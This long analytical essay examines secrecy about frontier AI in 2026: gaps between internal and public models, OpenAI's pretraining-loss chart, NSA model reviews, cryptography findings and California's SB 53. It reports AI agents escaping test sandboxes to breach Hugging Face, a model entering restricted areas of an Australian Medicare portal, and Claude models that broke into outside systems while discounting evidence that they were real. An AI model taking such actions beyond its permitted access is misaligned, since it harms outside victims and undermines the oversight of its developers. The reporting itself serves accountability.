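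Three weeks and half a year can both be right, because they describe different things. A company can hold a model for months that is only slightly better than its public one, or finish a much better one the week after a launch. The score method also depends on the pace of the trend, so if progress were half as fast, the same gap would equal six weeks. The method covers only the models on the graph. Before METR published the graph in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, so the omissions were at least a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders could know evidence was missing without knowing what it was.

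### Why the gap matters

How long a model stays unreleased matters to outsiders mainly because the company can use it in the meantime. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, argues that such models will do a great deal before launch. Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. In the first, a company uses a system for AI research without realising that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. This work would give the system access to computers and to the training of its successors. In the second, AI speeds up AI research so much inside one company that a few people gain enormous power before voters or governments notice.

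They also think that some of the most capable systems may stay internal for their entire working lives, so no launch would reveal them to the public. They concede that no public evidence shows whether companies watch their internal models less carefully than their products. They propose that before using a highly advanced model internally, a company describe its capabilities and safeguards to cleared staff and government agencies rather than to the public, perhaps in exchange for energy supplies and help with security.

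The AI Frontiers article gives more weight to theft. It argues that a rival state that waits for public releases will always be behind, so unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing. To show that this could happen, it cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. It adds that Google described its security for one 2025 model as in line with the second of five levels in a scheme from the research organisation RAND. Only the fifth level would keep out the world's most capable attackers. The article also notes one advantage of the gap between internal and public models, since defenders with early access could repair weak software before everybody has the same tools.

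METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, offers a better argument for some secrecy, which is that thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. METR compares this to software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce publicly on the day they find them. It proposes that companies publish how they decide when to train and use stronger models, without sharing everything about those models. But it also argues that people put at risk by a company deserve to know what the company is doing about the risk.

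That last argument answers the objection from missing duties by specifying a duty and the people to whom a company owes it. In early 2025 the risk was still mostly a forecast, so a company could reasonably reply that its unreleased models had harmed nobody. That reply was harder to give after the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most revealing voluntary disclosure so far is a chart of how well OpenAI's models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed this.

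Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then average the negative logarithms:

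loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

This number is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

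In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the data as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 (0.12) than in the more than three years before them (0.07). OpenAI's chart also included an internal model further ahead, which METR plotted but left out of the fit.

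The factor of seven is based on only 13 models, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted. The factor is large partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat for years, so almost any real progress would look like a large multiple. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because the loss had been falling all along.

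Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the chart may not correct for this. He reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having used little test data. Anthropic's separate data bend in the same direction, which makes a pure artefact even less likely.

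When loss falls faster, the same release delay hides a larger gap between a company's public and internal models. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after finishing it. The public model would lag the internal one by 0.006 in loss at the old rate and by 0.039 at the new one. By this measure, the model available to customers and regulators would be seven times further behind, even though the company's release practice had not changed.

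### What outsiders could have known before November

gw argues that the acceleration fits what was already public. By gw's account, people who follow the industry all knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud appeared around the point where METR's line bends. Add a company catching up on delayed work with a lot of spare compute, and the curve needs no mysterious breakthrough.

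The tongue-in-cheek news site Tokenfeed reported that, at the launch of GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Read alongside the chart, the remark suggests that he had already seen the numbers. On its own it was very weak evidence, since technology executives promise great improvements at most launches, and a company with no better model in reserve has at least as much reason to do so.

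Public test scores can reveal some changes of pace but miss others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025 and that anyone could see this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. But Techkoll reports that neither that index nor METR's own index changes slope in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss does, so an outsider watching only the scores would have missed the acceleration in pretraining. Three METR researchers hypothesize that this happens because models also differ in how well they use long written answers, and gains of that sort raise test scores without changing the loss much.

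So outsiders could have guessed the direction but not the rate, which OpenAI could have told them. Its silence was still ordinary confidentiality, judged by the four questions from the first section. Outsiders could assume that OpenAI measured its loss, although probably few suspected how sharply it was falling. The information was valuable to rivals, as Pachocki said. His and Brockman's public remarks pointed towards large gains, so they created no false impression that pretraining had stalled. The industry recognised no duty to disclose this number, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. The delay was also shorter than the nine months from February to November suggest, because OpenAI needed several new models before it could know that the trend had changed.

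The case for a moral duty is somewhat better, since people who worry about AI that improves itself would have wanted the number as soon as OpenAI could see the trend. But OpenAI published it voluntarily, despite some disadvantage to itself, and within months of the change. Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information but strongly suspects that the passages Anthropic removed from METR's assessment contained the same kind of figures for Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic considered figures of this kind too sensitive to publish in early November, then published them in early December after a competitor had done so. That would be some evidence that the secrecy was about competition.

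### The attack on Hugging Face

Accidents can become public before a company has decided what to say about them. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

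OpenAI had been running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, through internal security tests in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Dubach (2026) writes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), dated 9 to 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, among other things, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it distributed to users.

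Without the attack, the public would probably have heard nothing about what that prototype was doing in July. The inquiry then found earlier activity. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays an account of a conference talk in which two OpenAI researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another inside the company's systems. If the model from May was also the July prototype, OpenAI had been running it for about ten weeks before the attack revealed it. The May date is firmer than any of the estimates of the gap because it comes from records of the model at work rather than from a launch schedule.

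The five days between the two announcements show little sign of concealment. Hugging Face was clearly entitled to know who had attacked it, and OpenAI supplied the answer within eight days of the last recorded action. The dates alone do not show how much of that time OpenAI spent finding the answer and how much it spent deciding what to say.

The details came more slowly. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI a seven-point update, according to Fortune (2026). IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not think there had been any malicious intent, but wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study. OpenAI answered that it was still conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. It later published a technical report of more than 30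 pages, in which it undertook, among other changes, to centralise and strengthen its incident response. A company might keep its first statement short because it is still investigating or because it hopes people will lose interest. The long report that followed makes the first explanation more likely.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review after July found that on 18 June one of its research models had entered restricted parts of a website where the Australian government publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company notified the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay.

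Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) draws its timeline from The Guardian, OpenAI's statement and other sources. The total delay was 84 days.

| Period | Dates (2026) | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 18 June to mid-August | About 58 days | OpenAI had not noticed the access |
| Late reporting | Mid-August to 10 September | About 26 days | OpenAI knew and was investigating |
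| Slow response | 10 to 22 September | 12 days | Services Australia had the notice but had not yet asked OpenAI for details |

More than two-thirds of the 84 days fall in the first row, the two months when OpenAI did not know its agent had been inside a government system. A company cannot hide what it has not found, so this part of the delay reflects poor monitoring rather than concealment, although late detection may be nearly as worrying.

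The 26-day delay is harder to defend. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It had a moral duty to warn the agency whose system its model had entered, and the agency could have used those weeks to check its servers. But OpenAI came forward before anyone accused it, which a company trying to hide the incident would be unlikely to do. Whether it also missed a legal deadline depends on reporting rules, which a later section covers.

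OpenAI contributed to the delay by sending its five-paragraph message to an inbox for the general public, which staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September but did not tell Australia's signals intelligence agency until the 15th. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra.

The two sides also disagree about what the model did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in September. If they confirm this and OpenAI knew it, the omission would be better evidence of concealment than the 26 days.

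Nolan notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Models may have suddenly become more dangerous that summer, but companies may also have been looking harder. OpenAI found the Medicare case only because it went back through old records, much as American analysts saw more lorries at Iraqi depots once they took more photographs. The lack of reported incidents before July is therefore poor evidence that nothing had happened. Both of OpenAI's cases also involved someone else's system, whereas a model that misbehaves only on its developer's own computers leaves no outside victim to report it.

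### What companies leave out or exaggerate

A company chooses which measurements to publish as well as which models to mention, and an accurate measurement can still mislead. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Somebody who had seen only OpenAI's loss data would have missed one of the biggest advances of the period. Raschka would like to see these results plotted against the compute used for each model, which OpenAI did not publish. That would help show whether the gains came from better methods or more chips.

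Secrecy can hide weak progress as well as a great advance. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years, and the company's secrecy about its loss data hid this. Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence", according to Tokenfeed, yet Mowshowitz puts its loss close to that of the older GPT-4.5. The description may still have been fair, since loss misses a lot, and customers could try GPT-5.5 and judge for themselves. They can't test a model they know only from an executive's remarks or an employee's account.

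Companies could also have reason to understate their progress. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits, partly in terms of loss, and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. At present a lower loss helps a company impress investors and recruits. Under such a rule, a company close to a limit would prefer to report a higher loss or, as Lorica says Anthropic has warned, to seek improvements through reinforcement learning, which would not show up in the loss. Each company now measures its loss on different data, so an outsider comparing two published curves could not tell which company was further ahead, let alone whether either had altered its figures.

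## What is known about government secrecy in AI

Governments can be secretive about AI in three ways. They use commercial models for classified work, they apply unpublished rules to models, and they could be secretly training their own frontier models. Journalists have documented a good deal of the classified use and, since the summer of 2026, some of the secret rule-making. Public claims that the United States or China has a hidden government frontier model are so far conjecture.

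### Classified use of commercial models

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies. The full account, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, relies on current and former officials. Part of the money would pay for infrastructure to power and cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchips. Congress had not yet approved the money, so the administration was also redirecting $800 million to get some capacity sooner.

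The officials said that a shortage of these chips kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those networks never connect to the public internet and run mostly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from its commercial ones. Cloud companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre to classified work, so the shortage would last for some time even if Congress provided the money immediately.

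The NSA had one advanced model, Anthropic's Mythos, which can run on older chips. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat in a dispute over whether the military could use its technology for "any lawful use". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, still let the NSA keep using Mythos. Officials said a classified contract, then nearly final, would keep the model away from Americans' data.

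All of this is ordinary confidentiality when judged by the four questions. Outsiders already knew that spy agencies used AI, and Congress had to vote on the spending. A White House spokesman complained about leaks and "unverified claims" and refused to discuss the shortage, but his refusal didn't create a false impression.

### What the chip shortage implies about a hidden project

The Times account is fairly strong evidence against a frontier project inside the NSA or the CIA as of May 2026. Running a copy of a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an agency with a secret cluster big enough for training could have run ChatGPT on a small part of it. An agency with a better model of its own would also have had little need for special permission to keep using a supplier that the Pentagon had blacklisted.

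Intelligence officials' complaints to reporters about a shortage are much weaker evidence about the rest of the government, because those officials may know nothing of a project elsewhere. The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and a military contractor could train a model in a commercial data centre that everyone assumes is an ordinary one.

Complaints like these are stronger evidence against a hidden project inside the two agencies than against one elsewhere, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example starts with a 5% probability of a project inside the agencies and assumes that such complaints would surface 10% of the time if it existed and 50% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the probability falls to about 1%. For a project elsewhere, the complaints might surface 40% of the time if it existed and 50% of the time if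 it did not, so the probability would fall only from 5% to about 4%.

Later purchases could also give the agencies enough chips to train a large model. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, including its share of the building, $9 billion buys 150,000 chips. That would be enough for training as well as for running other people's models, and a purchase order would not show which use the agencies intended.

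The request leaked before Congress had approved the money, which suggests that AI spending on this scale is hard to hide, though nobody knows how many other requests did not leak. Calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI have been public for years, but they are not evidence that one exists, since governments never act on many of the proposals they receive.

### Rules the public cannot read

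In May 2026, a few hours before the ceremony, President Trump called off the signing of an order on sharing new models with the government before release. In a June order, he told officials to devise a review framework. Nolan writes that under this order, the benchmarking process used to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" may be classified, and the director of the NSA makes the decision.

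OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration does not plan to publish it, so the public knows its contents only from people who heard about them. A developer may volunteer a model for up to 30 days of review before release. The framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

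During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees face limits on using it. If so, this is one of the few rules that covers internal deployment, and outsiders can't read its text.

Critics objected to the secrecy for several reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants firmer AI rules, wrote that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about over-regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, objected to hiding oversight inside the national security agencies. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from the few firms that took part.

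Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend. Questions about weapons or break-ins could instruct the wrong people, and a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass. But the topics could be published without the questions, as exam boards do with a syllabus. It is also hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing the review period or the definition of "state of the art", and the companies under review already know whatever definitions exist.

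The 2009 order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, and the smaller laboratories suspect officials of doing something close to that. The prohibition may not help these laboratories, because an administration can leave a document unpublished without classifying it.

The reviews may also be less voluntary than they sound. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which in some ways amounts to "a secret regulatory regime". He could not say why officials keep this quiet.

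This is the nearest thing to concealment in the government's rules. The secret was shallow from August if it is described as "reviews of new models", but deep until December if it is described as "the government has stopped models from coming out". In the second case, anyone who had read that the scheme was voluntary had a false picture. But VandeHei names no models and no legal power, and "rejected" could mean anything from the government forbidding a launch to a company agreeing to fix a fault. He calls the NSA's involvement smart and proactive, so he had no obvious reason to make it sound sinister.

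If he is right, outsiders also have to interpret company silence differently, because a laboratory that says nothing for two months after finishing a model may be waiting for the government and not free to explain.

### The cryptography findings

Internet encryption depends largely on two families of methods. One is RSA, which uses the multiplication of large primes, an idea Clifford Cocks had at GCHQ in 1973. The other uses elliptic curves. Engineers have been slowly replacing both with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should withstand a future quantum computer.

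In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

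They did not say which algorithms have the weaknesses, how their models found them, or exactly when. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Keeping the method secret makes sense because thieves as well as defenders could use it if it were published. Withholding the dates is a little harder to justify. Dates might help a rival judge how hard the discovery was, but they would also let outsiders check whether "promptly" was accurate.

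VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. These conversations began in the summer, so at least three companies and two agencies kept the matter quiet for months.

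The public first heard of the discoveries from the government. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", which they did not consider "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In that notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". Both descriptions can be true, because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still expose today's secrets. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare"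 (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

### What outsiders guessed

In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its research on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Rumours started about a week before the public announcement on 30 November, though most were about something else. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and that a website then appeared listing eminent cryptographers and promising a statement. People took the website as a sign of disaster, so the group the cryptographers had formed to give calm advice helped start the panic. When Anthropic published the research, the cryptographers reported that it broke no standard in use.

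Anyone who announced in late November that AI had secretly broken encryption was therefore wrong about the lattice research. As with Iraq, the alarm should be judged against the claim people made, so it counts as a false alarm. But Anthropic and OpenAI did have undisclosed findings about other cryptography, so anyone who concluded on 30 November that the companies were hiding nothing would also have been wrong.

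After 2 December people tried to work out which algorithms had the weakness. The NSA could not tell operators what to remove without revealing something about it. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency's guidance was to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", which cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic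 curves were affected.

Valsorda and Schneier together are better evidence than three newspapers quoting one employee, because Valsorda worked from a public document and Schneier from a person. They are not entirely independent, since Schneier's source may have read the same document. Prince's advice is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cautious engineer would say "assume both" even if he knew that only one had the weakness. The Financial Times also reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version most websites use.

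### The reported request to pause

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close touch with the agency. The Information had earlier reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Faisal (2026) summarises both stories in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

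*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the work at the NSA's request. Google paused in November and Anthropic, according to one of the two, as early as October. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at any significant finding, and limits on what paying customers could attempt. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei confirms the request but is unsure whether every company complied.

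The request itself quite likely happened, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources. None of the parties has confirmed it outright, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

The joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities, and called this best practice. If Anthropic had by then spent two months in what Reuters calls a holding pattern, someone who read only the statement would have been misled. Both accounts may be accurate, because checking what a model can do before release is different from using it to search for new attacks. Newspapers had already reported the pause, so few people are likely to have been misled.

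### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) favours caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. She argues that no one can assume a piece of mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If legitimate researchers stop, their adversaries may carry on and find the same weakness first. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

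The case supports her, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third group could presumably do the same. GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but American researchers found it independently after about four.

Intelligence officials instead fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. Goldwasser's argument does not fully address this, because a rival who would have needed two years to find an attack could have it next week if an American laboratory finds it first and guards it badly. The disagreement depends on how far behind the rivals are, how secure the laboratories are, and how long the repair takes. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will surely be slower. A short pause while they move could help if rivals are a year behind but would mainly keep defenders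 ignorant if rivals are only weeks behind, and no outsider knows which is true.

### The four questions applied to the cryptography case

Until 2 December the findings were a deep secret, meaning that outsiders did not know they existed, at least as weaknesses in encryption that people were using. Since then they have been a shallow secret, meaning that their existence is public but the details are not. Most companies and most cryptographers still lack the details too, but the NSA, the agency best able to judge the danger, has had them for months.

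The record on misleading statements is good but not perfect. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, points to a 3 December notice from NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards. NIST wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That sentence appears to concern the published lattice work, but a hurried reader could easily take it as reassurance about the private findings. NIST also told organisations in the notice to move faster, so a reader who made this mistake would still have received the right advice.

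The companies had a moral duty, if not a legal one, to warn the people who rely on the weak algorithms. Those people got the useful advice, to change their encryption soon, without the details that would have helped attackers. It is unclear how late the warning came, because the companies are withholding the relevant dates. On present evidence, keeping the findings secret was ordinary confidentiality, and it was handled fairly well. Keeping the pause secret is harder to excuse, because a limit on research affects people outside the companies and attackers would have learned little if it had been announced.

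Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had known of the weaknesses for years and kept them for its own spying, though he offers no evidence that it did. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had exploited a serious flaw called Heartbleed for at least two years, which the agency denied. VandeHei writes that the companies' progress spooked the NSA, but this doesn't show whether it already knew of the weaknesses. The agency would be alarmed and ask for a pause if they were new to it, or if it was about to lose a tool it was already using.

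### Beijing Military City

The best-known suspicion about a hidden Chinese project is that a vast military complex under construction in south-west Beijing could shelter a data centre for training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests this as a personal opinion in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*.

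According to the Financial Times reporting that Webster cites, the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and is under heavy security, with signs of underground construction that satellites cannot see into. None of this concerns computers, and all of it is what one would expect of a hardened command centre, which Webster himself thinks the complex probably is.

The rest is his reasoning about what the site would allow. A military headquarters would explain the guards. The site has room to expand, for instance over a nearby golf course. A lake next to it could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. Developers also prefer one huge campus to several scattered ones, because chips that train a model together lose time when data must travel between sites.

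These points show that someone could build a data centre there, as they could on many large plots near water. The argument about scattered sites, even if correct, supports building one big campus but gives no reason to build it at this site. Webster also calls the complex far bigger than Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, which he puts at about 92 acres. That seems to be the floor area of the buildings, since Meta announced four million square feet, or 92 acres. Meta's plot covers more than 2,000 acres, which makes it the larger of the two sites by land area.

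Webster reports that a preliminary look, which he describes as non-specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to hide any evidence. That is true, but the same reasoning misled analysts over Iraq. The conjecture would be more plausible if someone found something that a training campus needs and a bunker does not, such as a power supply large enough for a city. Until then, the site should barely raise anyone's estimate of how likely a covert Chinese project is.

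### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI companies, could not travel abroad freely. Governments have restricted the movements of weapons scientists in the past, but similar limits on AI researchers do not by themselves show that a secret programme exists.

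There are at least three more ordinary explanations. Chinese officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, a concern any country with valuable technology might have. They also reportedly feared that the United States could detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at American request in 2018. Keeping researchers at home also makes it harder for foreign companies to hire them.

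DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so travel limits can coexist with unusual openness about the work. The NSA is considering clearances that would put American cryptography researchers under a similar but milder control. In their case the reason is known, because the government wants to protect findings that companies have already reported to it.

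## Disclosure laws, company filings and confidential audits

OpenAI could keep its pretraining loss private for most of 2026 because no law entitled anyone to the number. Where a law does require disclosure, withholding the information is concealment. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently created disclosure duties for frontier models. For unreleased models, companies mostly owe the information to officials rather than the public, so outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company has complied.

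### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's public collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, whenever they deploy a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own staff use triggers no public report.

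A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The office must limit the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot get them through records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators changed that and cut the maximum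 penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Outsiders cannot tell a company that has sent the office everything from one that has sent nothing. Only the office can notice the violation, and only if it knows the company has a model to report on.

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule turns what could have been a deep secret into a shallow one, because readers learn that something is missing and roughly what sort of thing it is.

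SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban does not cover other subjects. In the first section's invented case, a chief executive tells a legislative committee that the public model is the best the company has. That is concealment, but it would probably not violate SB 53 unless the executive was also talking about catastrophic risk. The ban covers all frontier developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

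A letter from Anthropic to Congress shows how hard the rule would be to apply. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, but in September Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned, partly because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. The letter therefore looks like a half-truth in effect, though Anthropic may have believed it, and the public withdrawal is some evidence against deliberate concealment.

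A large developer is also liable if it breaks its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the company created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its better-known safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches risks from internal use, but a company can do that without committing itself to much.

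### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. OpenAI's 26-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal would have exceeded the 15-day limit if the event had counted as a critical safety incident.

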